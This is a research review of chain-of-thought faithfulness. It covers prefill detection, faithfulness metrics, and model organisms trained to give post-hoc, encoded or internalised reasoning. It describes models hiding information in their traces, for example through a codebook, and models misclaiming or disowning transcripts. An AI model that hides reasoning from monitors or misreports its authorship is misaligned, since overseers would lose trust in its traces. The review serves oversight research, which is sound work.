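Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked each model 1,527 questions of taste, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept those on which the model always made the same choice, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Trivial topics help separate noticing inserted text from objecting to its content. A model might object to an inserted plan to seize power because the plan is harmful, without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

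The researchers then placed a passage, called a prefill, in the model's own turn, and the model continued as if it had written the passage. The passage argued either for the model's usual choice or for the alternative. It was a piece of reasoning, the opening of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. In the main tests, the tested model had written the passages itself, but it did so on instruction and in a separate conversation, so they were not what it would normally have written at that point.

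Opus normally prefers origami. In one trial, the inserted reasoning leaned towards knitting and broke off in the middle of a sentence about how pleasant soft yarn might be. Opus finished the sentence by calling yarn more enjoyable to work with than paper, ended its reasoning there, and still chose origami.

Wang and colleagues measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer immediately. They measured resistance by having another language model judge whether the final answer departed from the position in the inserted passage, even if only by hedging. In the origami trial, Opus both detected the passage and resisted it.

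When inserted reasoning opposed its preference, Opus had a resistance rate of 48.6% and a balanced accuracy of 67.6% for detection. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of altered cases that the model flags, $d$, and the share of unaltered cases that it correctly leaves alone. Opus raised no false alarms, so the second rate was 100%:

$$67.6\% = \frac{d + 100\%}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = 2 \times 67.6\% - 100\% = 35.2\%$$

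Opus therefore caught only about a third of the altered cases. Its score looks higher because a model that never flagged anything would get 50%.

A model that recognised and ignored about a third of the edits to its reasoning would still distort a faithfulness test. Suppose the edits would change its answer 60% of the time if it took them all for its own work. If it ignored 35% of them, regardless of which ones would have changed the answer, the researcher would see a change in only 39% of cases (0.60 × 0.65).

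### Resisting a passage without recognising it

That calculation assumes that a model ignores the passages it recognises and treats the rest as its own. Opus did not behave so neatly. These are its approximate results for inserted reasoning that opposed its preference, partly worked out from the totals:

| | Flagged the passage | Did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted the passage | 24% | 25% |
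| Followed the passage | 11% | 40% |

Opus resisted about two-thirds of the passages it flagged and fewer than two-fifths of the others. Recognising a passage may have led Opus to reject it, or Opus may have flagged the passage because it had already rejected it. Opus was asked about tampering only after it had answered, and an answer that contradicts the reasoning before it is a clue to tampering. In one explanation, Opus said it was suspicious because the reasoning had favoured saltwater while the answer was freshwater.

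Other results suggest that resistance depends more on what a passage argues than on who seems to have written it. When other models reworded the passages, the odds that Opus would detect them rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also tried more serious questions, about ethics and about statements such as wanting more power. On these, Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting it fell to 52.7%, barely above chance. Opus almost never disowned the text. In one case, the inserted reasoning began to argue that a visit to a government office was more pleasant if the staff were rude and the wait was long. Opus briefly continued the argument, remarked that it was overthinking the question, and gave its usual answer.

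A model can therefore return to its usual answer while treating the inserted text as its own mistake. The same can happen on problems with a right answer, because a model that is good at finding errors can correct one no matter who made it. Von Recum and colleagues gave models worked solutions from an existing benchmark and asked them to find the first wrong step. On multistep arithmetic, the reasoning model QwQ-32B succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the older GPT-4.

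In the same paper, correcting for irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes lengthened reasoning traces by more than 200%. Researchers who record only the final answer would miss this sign that the insertion affected the reasoning.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Wang and colleagues also tested three open models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, which almost never flagged inserted text. Their near-chance scores match what Napa and colleagues found. Most of the higher scores came from Claude models, which Napa and colleagues could not test because the developers of leading closed models do not let outsiders prefill the reasoning. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also closed, did no better than the open models.

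The gap between models was enormous when the researchers made the inserted text absurd. They had a model rewrite the passages entirely in capital letters, with plenty of exclamation marks, or in the dialect of a seventeenth-century pirate. These are the shares that each model flagged:

| Model | Capital letters | Pirate dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.2% | 93.2% |
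| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-coder | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-coder could very likely distinguish shouting from its normal style. It probably either did not connect the strange style with the question about tampering or answered "me" by default. A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model processes foreign text as it would its own.

The tasks also differed. A paraphrase of a correct step gives a model nothing to disagree with, whereas half of the passages in the preference study opposed a choice that the model had made seven times out of seven. This difference probably contributed to the gap in detection, but not much. For Opus, the odds of detection were 1.7 times as high when a passage opposed its preference as when it agreed, and rewording by another model had a much larger effect.

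The wording of the question had a large effect on Opus, which did worse when the question did not mention the possibility of a prefill. In a separate comparison, its balanced accuracy for opposing passages of reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason before giving its verdict. But wording can't explain why the open models did so badly in the other study, since Napa and colleagues had warned them about tampering and, for complete traces, left them room to reason about it.

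The Claude results are also limited as evidence about reasoning traces because Wang and colleagues could not prefill Claude's real reasoning either. They turned it off and put the passage at the start of the visible reply, in a block labelled as thinking. Opus seldom writes such a block in reply to a casual question. When the researchers let it explain why it had flagged these passages, 97% of the explanations cited an unusual format or structure, mostly the block itself.

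The published examples of Opus's untouched replies also contain a labelled block, and Opus raised no false alarms on untouched replies in the main test. If all of those replies had a block, the block can't be what distinguished the altered cases, and Opus's explanations are a poor guide to how it detected them. If some didn't, Opus may have detected the block and not the foreign reasoning. In either case, a labelled block in a reply is not the reasoning trace that Claude normally produces, so we can't assume that Claude would catch a third of the edits to its real trace.

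### Clues unrelated to who wrote the text

A model can also give the right verdict for a reason unrelated to authorship. Wang and colleagues showed models long transcripts of programming tasks, some their own and some by other models, and asked whether they had written them. Some models were more likely to claim a transcript if the task had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

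Such habits make a detection rate meaningless unless it is compared with the rate for untouched text. Opus 4.5, for instance, denied writing 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously harmful, such as sabotaging research. The researchers had no harmful transcripts that Opus had written, so they could not measure how often it would deny writing those.

The software that runs an experiment can also leave clues. When the researchers reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, their testing program sometimes added a tag containing a long string of code. The transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the models received it, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as evidence of tampering. Removing the tags shifted Opus's verdicts by 24 percentage points on ordinary chats. On programming tasks, the verdicts shifted by 8.5 points in the other direction, but that was only four of the 47 transcripts.

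Faithfulness experiments also save traces, edit them and feed them back to a model, so they could have the same problem. Researchers can guard against it by checking the exact text the model receives and putting some unedited traces through the same process.

Researchers can also make inserted text much harder to detect. Wang and colleagues showed models five of their own unaltered replies, then had them write new passages to insert. For inserted reasoning, Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% and Sonnet 4.5's from 89% to 4%. The same model had written both the old and the new passages, so the difference lay in how closely the text resembled its usual replies. Macar and colleagues also found that fit matters more than authorship. Because the detection rate depends so heavily on how researchers make the insertion, no single rate can be used to correct the results of other experiments.

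### Reactions that models do not report

Most faithfulness tests do not ask the model about tampering, and models seldom mention it unprompted. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and told 14 models only to continue. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations, even though several could identify replaced turns fairly well when asked. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, similarly describes the ability to notice tampering as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

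Silence does not mean that foreign text has the same effect as the model's own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about each next word, using the entropy of their predictions:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives the word $v$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next word and rises as more words become likely. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model processed all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Overall, G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on text a model generated itself. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

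They trace part of this effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest word was, given what the model had predicted. Changing the signal changes the model's uncertainty. The models could also report when someone had prefilled their reply, but this ability relied on a separate mechanism that became active only just before they answered the question. A model could therefore fail to report an insertion and still continue less confidently because of it. These experiments used ordinary replies, so the effect may differ in long reasoning traces.

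If a model becomes less certain when it reads wording it did not write, its answer may change even when the edit leaves the argument intact. A faithfulness test would then overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning, which is the opposite of the error that rejection could cause.

A researcher can help separate these effects with a control edit, a version of the step that comes from the same outside source as the altered one but keeps the original meaning. If the answer changes much more often after the altered version, the content is probably responsible. If both versions change it equally often, the cause may be the wording or the interruption. But this control does not show whether a model rejected the altered version because it came from outside or because it was wrong. For that, the researcher would also need mistakes the model made itself, which they can collect by resampling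 on problems it sometimes gets wrong.

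## Testing faithfulness metrics with explanations built to be right or wrong

A control edit makes a faithfulness test fairer, but it doesn't show whether the test's results are correct. Checking that requires rationales already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Expert labels can't provide this knowledge, since the experts see only the text of a trace. Some researchers have instead tried to establish in advance which rationales are faithful, either by controlling what a model treats as fact or by training it to reason badly in a known way.

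### Two copies with the same answer and different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edit models in pairs. In one pair, both copies deny that Paris is the capital of France, but one does so because it treats Berlin as the capital and the other because it treats London as the capital.

In the main experiments, each edit is only a line in the prompt. The prompt might state as a new fact that Satchel Paige, a baseball player, professionally plays hurling, and then ask whether he plays baseball. The two "copies" are therefore the same model with different prompts. For comparison, Zaman and Srivastava also used MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into a model's parameters. They built four tasks:

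| Task | Question | One copy's reason | The other copy's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | No, she is a researcher | No, she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country? | France, because both are capitals | France, because both are cities there |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? | Two: grape and kiwifruit | Two: countertop and kiwifruit |
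| Multi-hop reasoning | Was the original James Bond actor born near the Washington Monument? | No, he was born in India | No, he was born in Germany |

In the analogy task, one copy of the model keeps the real capitals, while the other has false capitals for some countries, such as Osaka for Japan. The second copy should be able to use only the reason about cities.

### Scoring a metric by its diagnosticity

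Diagnosticity is how often a metric gives the faithful explanation in a pair the higher score. For a metric $F$ and a set $Z$ of pairs, each with a faithful explanation $u$ and an unfaithful one $v$,

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbb{1}\,[\,F(u) > F(v)\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Here are five invented pairs, scored by a metric that gives any number and by one that gives only 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful):

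| Pair | Continuous: faithful | Continuous: unfaithful | Yes-or-no: faithful | Yes-or-no: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The continuous metric ranks four of the five pairs correctly, so its diagnosticity is 0.8. Its narrow margin on pair 3 counts as much as its wide margin on pair 4. The yes-or-no metric ranks one pair correctly and ties on the other four. Ties count as failures, so it scores 0.2, although it never scores an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one. If each tie counted as half, it would score 0.6.

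The rule about ties also lowers the chance score for yes-or-no metrics. If a fair coin toss determined the metric's answer for each explanation, it would tie on half the pairs and win a quarter of them, scoring 0.25 rather than the 0.5 that Zaman and Srivastava use as their baseline.

### Two versions of the paper

The paper's conclusions changed between versions. The first version, from February 2025, tested seven metrics on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four were the tests by Lanham and colleagues (cutting, mistakes, paraphrase and filler), scored by how much the probability of the answer changes. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. Counterfactual edits insert a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer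 and to the explanation, and compares the two sets of estimates. No metric scored above 0.5 in every case, and Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all of them often fail to beat chance.

The two yes-or-no metrics, simulatability and counterfactual edits, scored close to zero, partly because ties counted as failures. The design of the simulatability test makes ties almost inevitable, because an observer will predict that the model answered no whether the explanation reads "No, because Berlin is" or "No, because London is".

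The later version omits counterfactual edits, because that metric requires the model to write a new explanation and so can't score one from outside. Simulatability now scores about 0.50 on every task, as it would if ties counted as half. These are the later results, with Qwen's score before Gemma's:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP (explanation after the answer) | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
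| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Cutting short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP (explanation before the answer) | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

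Filler now scores above 0.5 in all eight columns of results, and Zaman and Srivastava call it the most reliable metric overall. They also find that continuous scores usually outperform yes-or-no versions of the same test. On fact-checking with Qwen, for example, filler scores 0.83 in continuous form and 0.50 in yes-or-no form.

### Why filler comes out on top

The filler score is the drop in the probability of the answer when dots replace the explanation. Let $x$ be the prompt with its new fact, $a$ the answer, and $d$ the dots. If the model gives the same answer after either explanation, then

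$$F(u) - F(v) = [\,p(a \mid x,u) - p(a \mid x,d)\,] - [\,p(a \mid x,v) - p(a \mid x,d)\,] = p(a \mid x,u) - p(a \mid x,v)$$

The probability with dots cancels, so the metric gives a higher score to whichever explanation leaves the model more confident in its answer, regardless of how much the model needed an explanation.

The cancellation is exact only if the rows of dots are identical. In the standard version, three dots replace each character, so a longer explanation becomes a longer row. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with one short string, which raised diagnosticity on fact-checking to 0.95 for Qwen and 0.93 for Gemma. They tried five symbols, and Qwen scored 0.948 with each, as expected from the subtraction. They suggest that the short string works better because it is a more natural corruption, but the reason may simply be that it removes the effect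 of length.

The metric that cuts explanations short probably benefits in the same way on fact-checking. In one published example, cutting the explanation that Paige "professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball" to "Satchel Paige profess" lowers the probability of "no" from 0.96 to 0.05. An explanation that named a different sport would leave almost the same text after the cut.

The benchmark thus rewards a metric for detecting that an explanation matches the fact in the prompt. A match is some evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation that contradicts the prompt is unlikely to give the model's reason. But researchers normally use the filler test to judge how much a model relies on its traces, for example on one task compared with another. The part of the score that measures reliance cancels out in this benchmark, so high diagnosticity doesn't support that use.

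Some of the weaker metrics may have performed worse because of poor edits. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters inserted the mistakes and wrote the paraphrases. To add a mistake to "Yaoundé is a city in Cameroon as Tokyo is a city in Japan", it replaced "Japan" with "desert". When it paraphrased an explanation about P. G. Wodehouse and *The Hunger Games*, it added its own answer to the question, which changed more than the wording.

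### Whether the edits took hold

All of these scores assume that the edits worked. To check, Zaman and Srivastava compared the perplexity of the two explanations in each pair. For a text of $n$ words or word parts,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid \text{everything before } w_i)\Bigr)$$

so text that the model would be likely to write has a low perplexity. In a copy that treats Berlin as the capital, the explanation about Berlin should have a lower perplexity than the one about London.

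On fact-checking, the faithful explanation had the lower perplexity in nearly every pair. This check is easy to pass because the faithful explanation repeats the new fact from the prompt almost word for word. A model can assign a high probability to a phrase it has just read without using that fact to answer the question. Perplexity itself, used as a faithfulness metric, would beat every metric in the table on this task.

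On analogies, the faithful explanation had the lower perplexity in fewer than half of the pairs. Zaman and Srivastava think the false capitals conflicted with facts the model had learned too well. Wording may also have contributed, since "The capital of France is Paris" is a very familiar sentence and could have a low perplexity even in a copy that treats another city as the capital. Fact-checking pairs avoid this problem because the two explanations differ only in the substituted detail. The analogy labels are therefore unreliable, and so is any conclusion from CC-SHAP's 0.94 with Gemma or its 0.32 with Qwen.

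Editing Qwen's parameters with MEMIT, instead of putting the new fact in the prompt, improved results on the perplexity check for analogies and counting but made them much worse for fact-checking. Filler's diagnosticity fell from 0.83 to 0.50 on fact-checking, which failed edits could explain, but it also fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on counting, where the edits seemed to have worked better. The difference between editing methods was statistically significant only on fact-checking, so the fall on counting may be noise. Still, filler's success may depend on having the new fact in the prompt.

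### Explanations that the model writes itself

A program or another model wrote the explanations in the main experiments, so they may be off-policy for the models under test. Zaman and Srivastava therefore also had the edited copies of Qwen write their own explanations. Diagnosticity was generally higher with synthetic explanations, but not statistically significantly so. In the first version of the paper, the metrics' scores on synthetic explanations and on the model's own correlated at 0.90 to 0.99. This seems to justify using synthetic explanations, which take far fewer resources to produce.

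Most of that agreement came from the gap between the two yes-or-no metrics and the rest. If two metrics score near zero with both kinds of explanation and the others score around 0.5, the correlation will be high even if the order of the others is completely different for each kind. Without the yes-or-no metrics, the paper's tables give correlations of −0.40, 0.84, 0.15 and 0.13 on the four tasks.

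In the later version, no metric scores near zero, and the high correlations disappear. For Qwen, they are −0.33 on fact-checking, 0.44 on analogies, −0.17 on counting and −0.21 on multi-hop questions. Correlations across seven rows of a table are imprecise, but the averages over the four tasks show how much the ranking changes:

| Metric (Qwen) | Synthetic explanations | The model's own explanations |
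|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Cutting short | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP (before the answer) | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Filler does best on synthetic explanations but no better than chance on the model's own. Paraphrasing goes from below chance to first place.

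The second column also has a weakness. Zaman and Srivastava found that the model's explanations for analogies and counting often didn't reflect the edits. If the copy that treats a countertop as a fruit doesn't mention countertops, its explanation may be no more faithful to it than the other copy's, in which case no metric could rank the pair correctly. Synthetic explanations reliably contain the difference the test needs, but they are off-policy because the model didn't write them.

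### Larger models and later citations

Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of the tests on larger Qwen models, all of them versions trained to follow instructions. These are the results for filler:

| Task | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Analogy | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Object counting | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Multi-hop | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

No metric showed a consistent trend with model size. On analogies, for example, the filler metric went from nearly always scoring the explanation labelled faithful higher to usually scoring the other one higher. Even at 7 billion parameters, the results differ greatly from those in the main table, where the 7B Qwen model scored 0.83 on fact-checking and 0.56 on analogies.

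Later work has nevertheless relied on the ranking. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that makes a model's answer depend more on its trace. They cite Zaman and Srivastava as showing that filler and cutting short are among the most reliable metrics, and adopt both as their main tests of this kind. The February 2025 version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper reported that every metric often fails to beat chance. The later version favours these two, but with synthetic explanations. With explanations that Qwen wrote itself, filler scored between 0.49 and 0.53, and cutting short between 0.49 and 0.60. The diagnosticity results therefore aren't strong evidence for choosing these two tests, though they may still be reasonable measures of whether an answer depends on its trace, which is what the training in *CASE* is meant to increase.

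### Controls in place of labelled pairs

Researchers can also check a metric without an answer key. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal state when it answers directly with its state when it answers after a trace. They used only questions on which it gives the same answer both ways. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates internal activity into distinct features, they identified the features that were active in both cases. They then deleted these shared features from the direct answer and recorded how far its probability fell:

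$$\Delta p = P(a) - P(a \text{ without the shared features})$$

They treat a larger drop as a sign of greater faithfulness. As a control, they deleted the same number of other active features, and in one test they also matched the overall size of the change. These deletions had almost no effect on the answer, so the drop was not just damage that any deletion would cause.

But these controls don't involve traces known to be unfaithful. The researchers also compared the two states at the point where the model gives its answer, so some shared features may represent the answer itself. Deleting those features would lower the answer's probability regardless of the trace's content. The metric can therefore pass every control and still provide little evidence about whether the trace is accurate.

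The study is more informative about the shortcut of measuring only how much the features overlap. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The researchers also found that shared features that mattered to the answer did not always appear in the words of the trace.

### Models trained to reason badly

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built models with known faults, called model organisms. They used three kinds of puzzle: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating with dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. A small Qwen model solved at most 18% of each kind without a reasoning trace and at least 92% with one, so solving them normally depended on the trace.

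They then fine-tuned copies of Olmo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples per puzzle. One copy learned from ordinary traces and served as the healthy comparison. Each of the others learned one fault:

- **Post-hoc reasoning:** the prompt gives the correct answer and asks for plausible reasoning before the model repeats it.
- **Encoded reasoning:** the trace replaces numbers and key terms according to a codebook. In the island puzzle, 1 becomes "minnow", 5 becomes "shark" and an island becomes a "reef".
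- **Internalised reasoning:** the trace works on an unrelated puzzle, and the correct answer to the real one follows.

Three scores are supposed to tell these faults apart. Let $p$ be the probability of the model's answer after its own trace. The other probabilities are for the same answer with no trace ($p_{\text{none}}$), with a paraphrased trace ($p_{\text{para}}$) and with a trace from an unrelated puzzle ($p_{\text{irr}}$). Then

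$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\log p - \log p_{\text{none}}}{-(\log p + \log p_{\text{none}})}$$

$$\text{paraphrasability} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p)}$$

$$\text{substantivity} = \frac{\log p - \log p_{\text{irr}}}{-(\log p + \log p_{\text{irr}})}$$

(Basu and Chakraborty used "necessity" for the effect of deleting single sentences. Here it concerns the whole trace.) All three scores lie between −1 and 1, and Liu and colleagues expected these patterns:

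| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc | Near zero | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

As training went on, necessity distinguished the post-hoc copy from the healthy copy, paraphrasability distinguished the encoded copy, and substantivity distinguished the internalised copy. Liu and colleagues measured the change in each metric with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation, and compared it with the change in the healthy copy. Some results did not match the predictions. On the island puzzle, the paraphrasability signal weakened later in training. The internalised and encoded copies were hard to train without losing accuracy, which Liu and colleagues suggest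 may explain some of the mismatches.

The paraphrasability signal was small. Across paraphrasing models and settings, the encoded copy's average score was between −0.02 and −0.05, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06, so many of its traces must have scored near zero, as healthy traces should. The score may detect a change in a model over many questions, but it can't reliably identify a single encoded trace.

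The formulas also exaggerate small changes when a model is very confident. If removing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.2, necessity is 0.88. A drop from 0.999 to 0.99 still gives a necessity of 0.82, although the model would give the same answer almost every time. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model needs its trace to get the answer, so it helps to look at the probabilities as well.

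### Whether trained faults resemble natural ones

The faults were in the test prompts as well as the training data. When Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc copy's trace to measure necessity, its prompt still contained the correct answer. Any competent model could repeat that answer, whether or not training had taught it to rationalise. The internalised copy was prompted to write about an unrelated puzzle, and the substantivity test replaced its trace with another trace about an unrelated puzzle. The encoded copy's prompt included the codebook and a worked example.

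A score that missed these faults would be useless, so the experiment is a reasonable first check. But it doesn't show that the scores would detect the same faults when the prompt doesn't cause them. For a more demanding version of the post-hoc test, the researchers could train a model to memorise the answers to certain questions, then ask those questions normally and see whether necessity fell.

Some evidence already suggests that instructed rationalisation differs from the faults that readers find in ordinary traces. For one of their probes, Angdembay and colleagues produced traces in almost the same way as Liu and colleagues produced their post-hoc examples. That probe did not help identify the traces that experts had labelled unfaithful. The experts' labels are uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detector for one kind of fault will find the other.

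The encoded copy seems even less natural, because any reader can see that minnows and sharks are odd in a grid puzzle. A codebook of sea creatures is therefore a poor model of the worrying case, in which a trace looks like ordinary reasoning but carries extra information in its choice of words.

Faults can also arise without anyone training for them. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), researchers trained small models on a simple task with one reasoning step and added varying amounts of noise to the training data. With little noise in the reasoning, the models' answers followed from the step they wrote. Beyond a critical level of noise, changing the written step barely affected the answer. During training, a model first reasoned step by step, then entered a phase of mixed reasoning, and later skipped the step. In the mixed phase, it became temporarily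 less certain as it dealt with conflicting information. A real model might likewise rely on its trace only some of the time. Scores tested on copies that have one fault in every example may work less well on such a model.

### Whether gains on one metric carry over to others

If several metrics measure faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should also improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They had a model write several traces for each question and scored the traces with one metric. They then trained the model either on the highest-scoring trace alone or on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring traces. Finally, they scored the trained model's new traces with all the metrics.

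They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on elementary science and one on logic. Five of their six metrics also appear in Zaman and Srivastava's paper: filler, cutting the trace short, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and CC-SHAP. The sixth changes the model's parameters to make it unlearn the information in one step of the trace, then checks whether the answer changes.

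Training on one of the four text-editing metrics improved another of the four in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the metrics had nothing in common, about half the cases would improve by luck, so there is some overlap, but not enough to treat the metrics as interchangeable. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Metric used in training | Cutting short | Adding mistakes | Filler | Paraphrasing (best at 0) |
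|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Cutting short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Filler training improved the score for cutting the trace short more than training on that score did. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse, as it did in 8 of 12 cases across the study. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two metrics conflict, since the added-mistakes metric rewards a model for changing its answer when the trace changes, while the paraphrasing metric rewards it for keeping the same answer. Ideally, a model would react to changes in meaning and ignore changes in wording, but training for sensitivity may make it react more to both.

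Some of the agreement between metrics could come from how researchers calculate them. The scores for cutting the trace short, adding mistakes and using filler all subtract a new probability from the probability of the answer after the full trace, so anything that raises the full-trace probability tends to raise all three scores. On the science questions, accuracy also went up in every training run, so the models had changed in more ways than the metrics were meant to capture.

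The results for the sixth metric are more persuasive because it doesn't share that starting value. Training on it improved the text-based metrics in 47 of 55 cases, and training on a text-editing metric improved the sixth metric in 40 of 48. On the science questions, filler training achieved about 83% of the gain from training on the sixth metric directly. This suggests that the metrics have something real in common, perhaps how closely the answer and the trace depend on the same knowledge.

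That common factor could still be something other than accurate reporting. In one published example, Qwen originally chose a spa trip as the best way to improve health, even though it wrote that the trip's main benefit might not be health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip fits best because rest promotes health. The new trace supports the answer much better, but the example doesn't show whether the trace describes how Qwen chose the answer.

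Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no gold metric exists and do not claim to have validated any of the six. After training on added mistakes, Llama's score on the added-mistakes metric nearly doubled, while its score on the cutting-short metric fell slightly. A developer who reported only one of these scores could therefore mislead readers about whether faithfulness had improved.

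## Predicting a model's behaviour from its own and outsiders' explanations

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their choices and give whatever reason seems plausible. In one study, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

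Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's accounts of their own behaviour with guesses by observers who had only read a description of the situation. The two were usually similar, even where both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared beliefs about what influences behaviour. Such beliefs are often right, so an accurate self-report doesn't show that someone introspected. A self-report that is more accurate than an outsider's guess would be better evidence.

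The same control works for language models. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 rejects a loan application and explains that "the debt-to-income ratio is too high." This explanation might help someone predict its next loan decision simply because lenders generally care about that ratio. If another model's explanation of the same rejection helped just as much, the improvement in prediction would not be evidence that Claude's explanation contains special information about Claude.

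### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. An explanation's simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. In the simplest version, the observer predicts the same output that the explanation is about, but the explanation can reveal that output. For example, "This review is negative because the plot drags" states the output, so it would help the observer even if the plot had nothing to do with the model's decision.

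Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. An explanation leaks if an observer can work out the output from the explanation alone, without the input. They calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, then average the two:

$$\text{adjusted gain} = \frac{G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{not leaking}}}{2}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 have no effect. The ordinary gain is 36 points, but the adjusted gain is 20.

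Using language models as observers creates further problems. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on test cases where the classifier was wrong half the time. An observer that always gave the true label would score 50%. With only a task description and the category names, observers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes there without any information about the classifier. Explanations added little to these scores.

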